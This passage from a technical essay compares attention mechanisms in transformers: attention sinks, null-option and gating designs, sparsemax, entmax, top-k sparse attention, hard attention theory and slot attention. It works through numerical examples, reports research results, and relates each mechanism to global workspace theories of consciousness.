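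The finding is even more surprising because each coefficient includes a factor that shrinks with every later token, which should favour recent tokens. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to the order of processing. At every layer, the first token influences all the later ones and receives nothing from them. In a simplified mathematical version of the model, they prove that the other tokens' vectors almost always end up pointing in the same direction as the first token's or in exactly the opposite direction.

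This mechanism has little to do with idleness, because the first token in this model pulls positions together, while an idle sink keeps them apart by adding nothing to them. The Mamba result therefore shows that a first token can dominate without normalization. It doesn't undermine the evidence that normalization drives sinks in transformers, where changing only the normalization made sinks appear or disappear. Nguyen and colleagues also extend their analysis to causal transformers, so the order of processing may add to the effect there.

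The other awkward case is a first token that does carry information. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, created one by lifting the causal mask for the start marker in a single layer while the model processed its prompt. The marker could then attend to the whole prompt, and all later tokens could use the result. Among 500 prompts, the marker's vector identified the right one up to 68% of the time in one model and 97% in another, compared with 0.2% for guessing.

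When the marker carried a better summary, its share of attention fell in all five settings that Zhu and colleagues examined, by between 2 and 52 percentage points, and the weight moved to the images, passages and questions in the prompt. If models attended to sinks simply to find a summary, the marker's share should have risen. The fall is what one would expect if a sink is useful because it delivers nothing in particular. However, the change altered the marker's key as well as its value, so the marker may have lost attention because it matched the queries less well. The models also answered more questions correctly on average, even the one in which the marker lost only 2 points, so some of the benefit probably came from what the marker now carried.

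### A winner that delivers nothing

Sinks partly answer the question of whether a softmax contest can end without a winner. Let the sink have logit $z_s$ and a value of zero. The head's output is then

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{z_i} v_i}{e^{z_s} + \sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

where the sums run over the other positions. The term $e^{z_s}$ stands exactly where Reynolds and Heeger's model of visual attention has the constant $\sigma$ that keeps responses to weak inputs small. A trained head can therefore recreate that constant by keeping a position with an empty value.

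The resulting threshold is gradual, whereas ignition is supposed to be all-or-none. A lone candidate gets 0.02 of the weight if its logit is 4 below the sink's, 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0.98 if it is 4 above. A failed ignition also keeps content out of the workspace entirely, while a sink suppresses only one head's output for one query, and other heads can still pass on the same content.

Sinks also make the usual measures of selection misleading. In the example with four bad matches, the largest weight is 0.974 and the effective number of positions is 1.2, so an idle head looks like one of the sharpest in the model. We have to exclude the sink to see how the head treats actual content. The remaining 0.026 of the weight is split equally among the four positions, so the head has selected none of them.

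A no-op sink wins the attention weight because it has nothing to deliver. That would make no sense in a global workspace, where all the processors receive the winning content. Broadcast sinks seem closer to the theory, since one position sends the same vector to all the others. But the sinks in DINOv2 send much the same signal whatever the image shows, whereas Baars's fire alarm is useful because it sounds only when there is a fire.

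## Give a head the option of selecting nothing

An attention sink is a workaround that requires the model to give up a real position, shrink that position's value and turn most queries towards its key. Designers can instead build the option of selecting nothing into the attention rule.

The table compares the main designs on a head that sees four equally bad matches, each with a logit of −3, and then four good ones, each with a logit of 3:

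| Rule | Weight of position $i$ | Total weight, logits of −3 | Total weight, logits of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax with 1 added | $e^{z_i} / (1 + \sum_j e^{z_j})$ | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Learned sink logit, here $z_s = 2$ | $e^{z_i} / (e^{z_s} + \sum_j e^{z_j})$ | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Gate $g$ on the output | $g\, e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ | $g$ | $g$ |
| Sigmoid, here with $b = -\ln 4$ | $1 / (1 + e^{-(z_i + b)})$ | 0.05 | 3.3 |
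| Softpick | $\max(e^{z_i} - 1,\, 0) / \sum_j \lvert e^{z_j} - 1 \rvert$ | 0 | 1 |

### A constant in the denominator

The simplest change, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023, is to add a constant to the softmax denominator. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) explains that this lets a head shrink all its weights together. If four positions each have a logit of −3, their exponentials are about 0.05 each and sum to 0.20. Standard softmax divides by that sum, so each position gets a weight of 0.25. Adding 1 makes the divisor 1.20, so each position gets about 0.04 and the four together get 0.17. If the logits are 3 instead, the exponentials are about 20 each and the extra 1 hardly matters.

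The added 1 acts like an extra position whose logit and value are both zero. It also restores the constant that divisive normalization has and softmax lacks.

But in a long text, many bad matches can together outweigh the null option. With 1,000 positions at −3, their exponentials sum to 50 and the bad matches take 0.98 of the weight. To keep their total weight at 0.17, the head would have to lower each of their logits to −8.5.

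OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models replace the 1 with $e^{z_s}$, where each head learns its own sink logit $z_s$. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes how the head applies the softmax to the positions and the sink together, then discards the sink's share without rescaling the rest. Each head can therefore set its own level for a good match, but that level is the same for every query, whereas the logit of a first-position sink can change with the query.

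In *Softpick*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) compared several attention rules in short training runs of models with 340 million parameters. By Gu and colleagues' measure, 35% of heads had a sink with standard softmax, 16% with 1 added to the softmax denominator, and 9% with a learned sink logit.

First-position sinks also persist in larger models that have a learned sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds them in the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss, mainly in the middle layers. It suggests that the model still needs the first token to supply a constant vector, which the learned sink cannot do because it has no value vector. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), Lai, Xu and colleagues tried a learned sink in a 10-billion-parameter pilot for a model that attends only to selected blocks of text. The learned sink took most of the spare weight in some heads, but the first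 token remained the main sink in others. Perplexity did not consistently improve, so they left the learned sink out of the final design.

### A sink is already a gate

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that a sink with a value of zero does the same job as a gate on the head's output. Let $w_s$ be the sink's weight. The other positions share $1 - w_s$ in the same proportions as they would without the sink. If $\tilde w_i = w_i / (1 - w_s)$ is the weight that position $i$ would have in that case, the head's output is

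$$\sum_{i \neq s} w_i v_i = (1 - w_s) \sum_{i \neq s} \tilde w_i v_i$$

The head in effect performs ordinary softmax attention over the real positions and multiplies the result by a gate, $1 - w_s$. Writing $L = \ln \sum_{i \neq s} e^{z_i}$ for the combined strength of the real positions, the gate is

$$1 - w_s = \frac{e^{L}}{e^{z_s} + e^{L}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(L - z_s)}}$$

The gate is the sigmoid of $L - z_s$, so it rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $L - z_s$ increases. For four logits of −3, $L$ is −3 + ln 4 = −1.61. With $z_s = 0$, the gate is 0.17, which reduces each ordinary weight from 0.25 to 0.04, as before.

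The identity is exact for a built-in null option and approximate for a first-position sink, whose value is only close to zero. The approximation seems good, because performance hardly changed when Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to exactly zero. The identity fails for a broadcast sink, because closing the gate then replaces the head's usual output with a constant vector.

If an ordinary sink already works as a gate, a separate null option is justified only if it avoids some drawback of the sink. Fu and colleagues argue that the sink requires queries to cluster near the first token's key while other keys stay away from it, which leaves less room to tell real candidates apart. Their plots show this pattern in ordinary models but not in models with a learned sink or a gate. The plots are only suggestive, because they reduce many dimensions to two and compare models that also differ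 in other ways.

Fu and colleagues also trained models that differed only in their attention rule. The average scores on ten benchmarks were:

| Parameters | Softmax | Learned sink logit | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.54 | 40.31 | 40.43 |
| 1 billion | 42.59 | 43.27 | 42.69 |
| 2 billion | 45.46 | 46.35 | 46.30 |

Both alternatives beat softmax at every size, but by less than one point. Fu and colleagues rank the gate first overall, although the learned sink did better at the two larger sizes in these runs. The gate led at all three sizes only when they added a training penalty that made the heads contribute more evenly.

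### A gate computed from the query's position

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested explicit gates in a model with 15 billion parameters, of which it uses 2.5 billion for each token. A learned matrix turns the vector at the query's position into numbers between 0 and 1, which then multiply the head's output. The best version has a separate number for every entry of every head's output. The variants had very different effects on the first token's share of attention:

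| Gate | Attention on first token (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 6.026 |
| One number per entry of each head's output | 4.8 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1 | 5.801 |
| Applied to the values instead | 29.7 | 5.820 |
| The same for every input | 36.4 | 5.917 |
| Confined to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1 | 5.900 |

The last row is good evidence that sinks exist to keep heads idle, because a gate that cannot close leaves the sink almost unchanged. But this gate still achieves nearly half of the best version's improvement in perplexity, so much of the benefit does not come from letting heads select nothing. Qiu and colleagues attribute that part to non-linearity. Without a gate, a head's value and output matrices combine into a single linear map, and a gate between them lets the head compute more than a linear map can. Extra parameters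 alone do not explain the improvement, since adding the same number through more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate lowered perplexity only from 6.180 to 6.130. It made a larger difference to stability. A deeper model of the same size trained successfully at a high learning rate only with the gate. The gate also helped when Qiu and colleagues extended the models' text window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Before the extension, the gated and ordinary models scored about the same on a long-text benchmark at 32,000 tokens. After it, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ordinary one scored 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks adapt badly when the position encoding changes, but they have no theory of why.

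A sink's gating effect depends on how well the keys match the query, whereas an explicit gate depends only on the vector at the query's position. In a head that links pronouns to names, an explicit gate can learn to close at commas. But at a pronoun in a text without names, it may well open, and the softmax will still distribute a total weight of 1 among poorly matching keys. A sink could help in that case, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that gated models may still form sinks.

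### Sigmoid attention removes the competition

Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, drop the shared denominator. Each position's weight depends only on its own logit and a constant $b$, so one position can gain weight without any other losing it. Because positions no longer compete, a head can select nothing, but it can also select everything, as the total of 3.3 in the first table shows.

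Because the weights' total isn't fixed, it can be too large early in training. If 4,096 logits are all near zero and $b$ is 0, each weight is about 0.5 and the total is about 2,048, which makes the head's output very large. Setting $b = -\ln n$ brings the total back to about 1.

With that setting, sigmoid attention matched softmax in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, averaging 49.5 on benchmarks against softmax's 49.4. At 4,096 tokens, training became slightly unstable and the sigmoid model scored 48.2 against 49.2. Ramapuram and colleagues fixed this by adding a normalization layer to the attention output. Sigmoid attention then scored 50.2 against softmax's 49.4, and 59.6 against 59.0 in models with 7 billion parameters. Its core computation also ran about 17% faster when the trained model was in use.

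But the repair partly counteracts the null option. The extra normalization layer rescales its input to a standard size, so if the whole attention output is small because nothing matched, the layer enlarges it again.

### Softpick can switch a head off completely

The other rules can make a head's output very small but not exactly zero. Softpick subtracts 1 from each exponential and replaces negative results with zero, so a position with a logit of 0 or less gets no weight. Plain ReLU attention also produces exact zeros. It solved Ran-Milo's trigger task without a sink, but Ramapuram and colleagues found it unstable in speech recognition.

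In Softpick, positions with negative logits still count in the denominator. Zuhri and colleagues first tried leaving them out, but then any positive logit, however small, made the weights sum to one, and attention sinks remained common. Positions with negative logits also received no training signal, so a head that had stopped attending to anything could not easily start again.

Softpick completely removed sinks from both model sizes that Zuhri and colleagues trained in full. With Softpick, one head that was a typical sink head under softmax wrote nothing for one sample text and attended to a few specific tokens in two others. Softpick performed about as well as softmax with 340 million parameters but clearly worse with 1.8 billion, where its accuracy at predicting a passage's last word was 43.5%, compared with 49.4% for softmax.

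Zuhri and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that irrelevant positions reduce the weight of relevant ones too much in long texts. Suppose one position has a logit of 2 and 999 others have −3. Softmax gives the first position 0.13 of the weight. Softpick gives it only 0.007, because each of the others adds 0.95 to the denominator instead of 0.05, even though it gets no weight itself.

The other possible reason is that heads stay switched off. At the end of training, 21% of the heads in the larger model wrote almost nothing for at least 95% of tokens, compared with 9% in the smaller one. Switching these heads off entirely raised perplexity only from 20.9 to 21.5 in the larger model, but from 26.5 to 65.4 in the smaller one. So the smaller model relies heavily on these heads at the few tokens where they are active, while many of them seem to be wasted in the larger model.

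### Whether a null option is a threshold for entry

A null option lets a weak candidate receive little or no weight even when it has no rival. With a learned sink logit, as with an ordinary sink, the candidate's weight falls gradually as its logit falls. Training could make this change sharper by scaling up all the logits. Softpick can produce a sudden jump in total weight, since four logits of −0.01 give a total of 0 and four logits of 0.01 give a total of 1. But if only one logit rises to 0.01 while the other three are at −3, that position gets a weight of just 0.004, which then grows smoothly with its logit.

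A single head's gate can therefore be made sharp, but a null option would still not produce ignition. Ignition is all-or-none across the whole workspace, whereas each head sets its own gate for each query. Gates in later layers depend on the outputs of earlier heads, so training could in principle make many of them open together.

Another problem with a sink is that its gate depends on the combined strength $L$, so a thousand unrelated bad matches can open it even when no single candidate matches well enough to be let in. Baars's processors can also combine their strength, but they do so in support of the same signal.

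Fu and colleagues averaged each head's gate over many tokens and found that a few heads were mostly open while many others stayed nearly closed, whether the model had a sink or an explicit gate. In their 2-billion-parameter models, largely the same heads were open on different datasets. These averages don't show what happens at individual tokens, but they suggest that how open a gate is depends heavily on which head it belongs to, whereas ignition should depend on whether the content is strong enough to cross a common threshold.

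## Use a rule that gives losers exactly nothing

A sink or a gate can suppress a whole head's output, but whenever the head is active, softmax still gives every position some weight. Other rules keep the weights summing to 1 but give low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero.

### Sparsemax cuts off low scores

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a rule that returns the valid set of weights closest to the logits:

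$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \lVert p - z \rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of probability vectors, which are lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. This operation is called a projection onto $\Delta$. For three positions, $\Delta$ is a triangle, and the vectors that contain a zero lie along its edges. When the logits are far apart, the point in $\Delta$ closest to them is on an edge or at a corner, so it contains at least one zero.

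The solution subtracts one threshold $\tau$ from every logit and replaces negative results with zero, so $w_i = \max(z_i - \tau, 0)$. Three steps give the threshold:

1. Sort the logits from highest to lowest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $1 + k z_{(k)}$ is greater than the sum of the top $k$ logits, where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest. These $k$ positions survive.
3. Add up the surviving logits, subtract 1 and divide by $k$.

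For the logits 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0, the second step compares 3 with 2 for the first position, 4 with 3.5 for the top two, and 2.5 with 4 for the top three. The third comparison fails, so only the top two positions get nonzero weight. The threshold is (3.5 − 1)/2 = 1.25, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.

If the text gains 1,000 more positions, each with a logit of 0.5, these weights stay the same. Under softmax, the first position's weight would fall from 0.53 to 0.004.

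Any two positions with nonzero weight differ in weight by exactly as much as they differ in logit. The top position's weight is therefore at least its logit lead over the runner-up. A lead of 0.5 guarantees it at least half the weight, regardless of the number of other positions, and a lead of 1 gives it all the weight.

However, the threshold is not fixed. As with softmax, only the differences between logits matter, so four equally bad matches still get 0.25 each. Sparsemax can give losers nothing, but every contest still has at least one winner. If the third logit in the example rises, that position gets nothing until its logit passes 1.25, and then its weight grows smoothly from zero.

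Exact zeros make training harder, because a losing position receives no gradient. In the example, raising the first logit by 0.1 moves 0.05 of the weight from the second position to the first, but raising the third logit by 0.1 changes nothing. If the third position held the information the head needed, training on this text would provide no direct signal to raise its logit. Martins and Astudillo present the zeros in the gradient as a way to save computation. When they tested sparsemax on judging how two sentences relate logically, it performed about as well as softmax and attended to fewer words.

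### Entmax lies between softmax and sparsemax

*Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) shows that softmax and sparsemax both choose the weights that maximize $\sum_i w_i z_i$ plus a bonus for spreading the weight, and differ only in the formula for the bonus. Softmax uses entropy, which has an infinite slope at zero weight, so giving a position a tiny weight always raises the bonus by more than it could lower the sum. Sparsemax uses a quadratic bonus with a finite slope, so a position with a low enough logit gets a weight of exactly zero.

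Other bonuses of this kind give a whole family of rules, called entmax:

$$w_i = \max\big((\alpha - 1) z_i - \tau,\; 0\big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

The threshold $\tau$ again makes the weights sum to 1. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, entmax becomes softmax, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is sparsemax. For the same four logits, and with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40, the rules give:

| Rule | Logit 2.0 | Logit 1.5 | Logit 0.5 | Logit −1.0 | Output |
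|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 16.4 |
| Entmax, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.005 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Hard winner-take-all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) brought entmax into transformers and found that different heads settled on different degrees of sparsity.

### Why entmax need not disperse

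Under entmax, a position below the threshold gets no weight, so a text can grow without taking weight from the winners. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* proves this. According to the paper, attention stays concentrated if the number of surviving positions grows more slowly than the text. If 1,000 positions survive out of a million, for example, the entropy is at most ln 1,000, half the maximum of ln 1,000,000. But if 1% of positions survive at every length, entmax can spread its weight more and more thinly as the text grows, just as softmax does.

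Entmax can also exclude too many tokens. When logits vary at random, the gap between the highest and the lowest tends to widen in longer texts, so a fixed threshold rule may leave too few tokens with nonzero weight. The paper therefore adds an adaptive version, ASEntmax, which multiplies the logits by $\delta + \beta (\ln n)^{\gamma}$. Each head computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for each query, and a negative $\gamma$ makes selection softer as the text gets longer.

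The researchers trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on longer ones. In one task, associative recall, the model had to look up the values that belonged to given keys. In another, it had to write out a sequence in reverse. They set $\alpha$ to 1.5 in both versions of entmax. The percentage of completely correct answers was:

| Rule | Recall, 64 times as long | Recall, 256 times | Recall, 1,024 times | Reversal, 2 times | Reversal, 4 times |
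|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8 | 80.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 98.3 | 90.6 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Softmax over the 32 highest logits | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 57.0 |
| Entmax | 92.7 | 66.8 | 9.3 | 86.0 | 28.5 |
| ASEntmax | 99.6 | 99.0 | 95.3 | 99.8 | 96.4 |

Exact zeros made a large difference in the reversal task. In the recall task, plain entmax did worse than softmax at 64 and 256 times the training length, so ASEntmax's success there depended just as much on scaling the logits. On a third task, copying a sequence, Scalable-Softmax did best even though it produces no exact zeros, scoring 95.8% against 86.6% for ASEntmax at 64 times the training length.

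Language models with 420 million parameters showed a similar split. All trained on texts of 2,048 tokens and performed about equally well on short texts. On scientific papers of 16,000 tokens, perplexity was 12.7 with softmax, 10.1 with entmax and 10.0 with ASEntmax, so zeros accounted for nearly all of the improvement. But when the models had to find a hidden item in a text of that length, the success rate was 0.8% with softmax, 1.2% with entmax, 75.2% with Scalable-Softmax and 97.4% with ASEntmax.

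A position can also lose because of its distance from the query rather than its content. In half the heads of these models, the position encoding lowers each position's logit in proportion to that distance. With softmax, the weight fades gradually as distance grows, whereas with entmax it is exactly zero beyond a cutoff, even for a good match.

### Top-k selection in large models

Several recent large models use a blunter rule, top-k attention, which keeps the $k$ highest-scoring positions and applies softmax only to those. With $k = 2$, the four example logits get weights of 0.62, 0.38, 0 and 0. Positions enter and drop out abruptly because selection depends on rank. If the third logit rises from 1.49 to 1.51, that position's weight jumps from 0 to 0.38 and the second position's drops from 0.38 to 0. One competitor displaces another, much as a new content displaces an old one in a workspace.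 When $k$ is in the thousands, though, the last position admitted usually has so little weight that replacing it has little effect.

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its version, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Before the ordinary heads run, a small component called the lightning indexer scores each earlier position $s$ for the query at position $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j} \max(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s,\; 0)$$

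The sum runs over the indexer's heads, which have their own queries and keys. The query's position supplies the weights $w_{t,j}$. The model keeps the 2,048 highest-scoring positions for each query, so in a text of 128,000 tokens, the last query attends to 1.6% of the positions. In a text shorter than 2,048 tokens, the model excludes no positions.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) first compresses every four tokens or so into one entry and then selects among the entries. MiniMax Sparse Attention, which Lai and colleagues built for a model with 109 billion parameters, selects whole blocks of text. A block's score is the highest score of any token in it, so one good match brings in up to 127 neighbouring tokens. The method always includes the query's own block.

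| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Larger DeepSeek-V4 model | MiniMax Sparse Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What competes | Single positions | Entries covering about 4 positions | Blocks of 128 positions |
| How many each query keeps | 2,048 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Which heads share the choice | All heads in a layer | All heads in a layer | Each group of 16 heads |

Picking the top $k$ passes no gradient back to the scores, so both companies train the indexer separately. For each query, DeepSeek added up the attention weights across all the ordinary heads, rescaled the totals to sum to one, and trained the indexer to match them. After 1,000 steps with full attention, DeepSeek switched selection on and trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps. The main model still learned from predicting text, while the indexer learned only from the matching task.

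DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality in its sparse model compared with the model's predecessor, and the sparse model scored four points higher on one independent test of reasoning over long texts. This comparison is imperfect, because the sparse model had trained on almost a trillion more tokens. Lai and colleagues trained their dense and sparse models on three trillion tokens each. They then took a model that had switched to sparse attention late in training and extended it to longer texts. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 45.9 on one benchmark suite, against 46.5 for full attention, and 72.1 on another, against 72.0. It did 2.1 points worse at reranking and retrieving documents and 2.4 points better at learning from examples in the text. The loss of quality therefore seems small but uneven across tasks.

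### A choice that many heads share

For one query in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, ordinary attention runs 1,024 separate contests. If all the heads in a layer share one selection of which positions can take part, there are only 32 selections, or 64 if each group of 16 heads shares one. In DeepSeek's design, all the heads in a layer can attend to the same selected positions for a given query, and to no others. This is closer to common access than a separate selection for each head would be. The indexer also learns from the heads' combined attention, so a position can be selected because it is moderately useful to many of them.

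Each head then runs its own softmax over the selected positions, so the heads share a list of candidates rather than a single content. The list is also very long for a workspace, whose capacity Dehaene and Naccache compare to three or four items. One query's selection also doesn't take places away from another. In MiniMax's design, Lai and colleagues found that nearly every query selected the same early block, which acts as an attention sink.

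*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that adjacent layers using DeepSeek's method select strongly overlapping sets of tokens, so later layers can reuse an earlier layer's selection. Reuse is meant to save time, because the indexer in every layer otherwise has to score all the preceding tokens. *IndexCache* (2026) explains that this scoring becomes a large part of attention's computation in long texts. The overlap is also some evidence that separate competitions in different layers can select the same positions, although sinks and very recent tokens may account for part of it.

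In *DeepSeek-V4*, a passage that loses in one layer can still contribute a coarse summary to the next, because layers that select entries alternate with layers that compress every 128 tokens into one entry and let each query attend to all of them. A text of a million tokens has about 7,800 of these compressed entries. Both kinds of layer also give each query direct access to the last 128 tokens, and both have a learned sink logit, so a head can give almost no weight even to the selected entries.

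### Hard attention keeps one position

Hard attention is top-k attention with $k = 1$. It is difficult to train because, as *SparseMAP* (2018) explains, the choice of the highest score is piecewise constant. A small change in the logits usually leaves the winner the same, so the gradient is zero.

One workaround draws a position at random, with the softmax weights as probabilities, and then makes choices that led to good results more likely. This trains the true hard rule, but the updates are noisy because each draw tests only one choice. Another workaround, the straight-through estimate, passes on the winner's value but updates the logits as if the head had used softmax. Its updates are less noisy, but they use the gradient of a function the head did not compute.

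Theorists have studied hard attention more than engineers have used it, partly because it is easier to analyse than softmax. They study which sets of strings a transformer can recognize at any length. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, considered models without position encodings in which each position attends only to positions on one side of it. Star-free languages are the sets of strings definable by joining patterns end to end and combining them with "or" and "not", without an operator for unlimited repetition. They include the set of strings in which no $b$ comes before an $a$, but not the set of strings with an even number of $a$s.

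Position encodings add some power, but *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) explains that transformers whose heads each keep one position still cannot decide whether the number of $a$s is even, or whether $a$s outnumber $b$s. Each layer combines the vector at one position with the vector at just one other. If there are about $n$ possible vectors at the start, there are about $n^2$ after one layer and $n^4$ after two. For a fixed number of layers, there are few enough possible vectors that a circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can compute the same function, and such circuits cannot solve either problem.

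A head that averages can compare the numbers of $a$s and $b$s. If each $a$ has a value of 1 and each $b$ a value of 0, equal weights make the head's output the fraction of $a$s, so the $a$s are in the majority when the output exceeds 0.5. One variant of hard attention can do this because it divides the weight equally among all positions that tie for the highest score. A head that gives all its weight to one position cannot make this comparison, because its output depends only on the value at that position.

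The rule for ties also matters. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Hard Attention*, studied transformers with limited numerical precision and no position encodings, in which each position sees only earlier ones. Hard attention can recognize exactly the same languages as softmax if the leftmost tied position wins, and more if the rightmost wins. For example, when all earlier positions tie, the rightmost is the previous token, which neither leftmost hard attention nor softmax can single out in this setting. This may help explain why transformers have trouble finding the most recent of several identical instructions.

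Softmax can imitate hard attention, but a fixed softmax cannot do so at every length. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* builds on Michael Hahn's 2020 theorem that, in a softmax transformer with fixed parameters, bounded position encodings and sufficiently smooth components, changing one symbol in a text of length $n$ changes the outputs only by an amount proportional to $1/n$. With hard attention, one symbol can change an output by a fixed amount at any length.

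One solution is to lower the temperature as the text grows. With a temperature of $1/n$ and suitable position encodings, a softmax transformer can reproduce everything that the transformers in Yang, Chiang and Angluin's theorem can do. The temperature generally has to be somewhat lower than the gap between the highest score and the next. With 1,000 positions and a gap of 1, a temperature of about 0.087 or less keeps the losers' combined weight below 0.01. A gap of 0.001 requires a temperature a thousand times lower.

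Softmax also has advantages over hard attention. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) points out that softmax can weight positions unequally, whereas hard attention that averages ties cannot. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) mentions softmax transformers of fixed depth that can tell odd from even counts, provided their position encodings grow fast enough with length. These results concern what softmax can do with suitable parameters, and *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that training may not find them, even under realistic assumptions about numerical precision.

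### What exact exclusion buys

Sparsemax and entmax would pass part of the test in which weak competitors join a text one by one, because the winner's share would stay constant until a newcomer crossed the threshold. But the newcomer would then gain weight gradually, and the earlier winner would have no advantage for having been there first. Top-k selection makes the change abrupt, though it also starts afresh for each query.

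A position can now receive exactly zero weight, but still only for one query and one head or group of heads. Even when all the heads in a layer share the same selection, the position can receive weight for the next query or in a later layer.

Engineers adopt sparse selection mainly to save computation. Lai and colleagues reduced the attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4 at a million tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* presents its selection as part of making texts of that length practical to process. Engineers train the indexer to match the attention weights that the heads already produce, so a good indexer drops positions that would have received little weight anyway, and the output hardly changes. Exclusion from the workspace has larger consequences, since in the attentional blink it keeps out a stimulus strong enough to reach awareness when shown alone.

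## Change the side that competes: slot attention

Under every attention rule described so far, the weight one query places on a position doesn't reduce the weight available to other queries. Slot attention keeps the softmax but divides one unit of weight per input among the queries, instead of one unit per query among the inputs, so one query can gain a share of an input only if another loses it.

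Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, designed the method to separate the objects in an image without being told where they are. A neural network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each small region. These are the inputs. The model also keeps a handful of vectors called slots, each of which should end up describing one object. All the slots use the same learned matrices and start from random values, so any slot can take any object. The model then repeats four steps, usually three times:

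1. It computes a query from each slot, and a key and a value from each input.
2. For each input, it scores the key against every slot's query and applies the softmax across the slots.
3. For each slot, it divides the resulting weights by their total, so that they sum to one, and averages the values with them.
4. A small recurrent network combines this average with what the slot already held.

If $z_{ij}$ is the logit of slot $i$ for input $j$, the second and third steps are

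$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_{kj}}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{l} a_{il}}$$

The first sum runs over slots and the second over inputs. With the logits from the earlier table of two queries and three keys, the first normalization gives:

| | Input A | Input B | Input C | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 (logits 2, 0, 1) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Slot 2 (logits 0, 2, 1) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
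| Column sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Dividing by 1.5 gives slot 1 final weights of 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33, similar to the 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 that ordinary attention gave the same query. The two methods differ more when slot 2's logit for A rises from 0 to 2. In ordinary attention, the first query's weight on A would stay at 0.67. In slot attention, A is now split evenly between the two slots, so slot 1's share of it falls from 0.88 to 0.5, and A's weight in slot 1's average falls from 0.59 to 0.45.

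### Competing to explain an input

Researchers usually say that slots compete to explain the inputs. Slots learn to explain them through training, since the softmax only measures how well a query matches a key. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask that marks where the picture applies, then combines the pictures, and the model is trained to make the result match the original image. *Invariant Slot Attention* (2023) describes the intuition that slots win the inputs whose part of the image they can reconstruct.

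Repetition can turn small differences between slots into large ones. *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics* (Joy, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect by removing every learned part of the method. Each logit is then the dot product of slot and input times a constant $\beta$, and each slot's new vector is the weighted mean of the inputs. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the slots start at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). With $\beta = 5$, slot 1's share of the first input is 0.73 in the first round, then 0.91, 0.98 and 0.99. With $\beta = 1$, it starts at 0.55 and falls towards 0.5, so both slots end up with the same average of the inputs.

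Slot attention is close to soft k-means, a clustering method that alternates between assigning points to centres and moving each centre to the mean of its points. Unlike a single softmax, it carries each slot's contents into the next round, so an early lead can grow, as it did in the toy network of two units that inhibit each other.

### The losers are readers

Every input has to divide its whole unit of weight among the slots, so a slot can lose the competition but no input can be shut out. Locatello and colleagues present this as an advantage, because it "prevents the attention mechanism from ignoring parts of the input". Even an input that matches both slots equally badly gives each of them half its weight.

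In a global workspace, contents can lose the competition for access. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* gives the example that many people who watch a video of two basketball teams and count one team's passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. On the workspace account, information about the gorilla may lose the competition and stay outside. In slot attention, the regions that show the gorilla would have to go to some slot, even if that slot also held the floor and the wall. *Concept-Centric Transformers* (2023) describes both slots that compete to explain inputs and a different design in which modules compete to write to a shared workspace.

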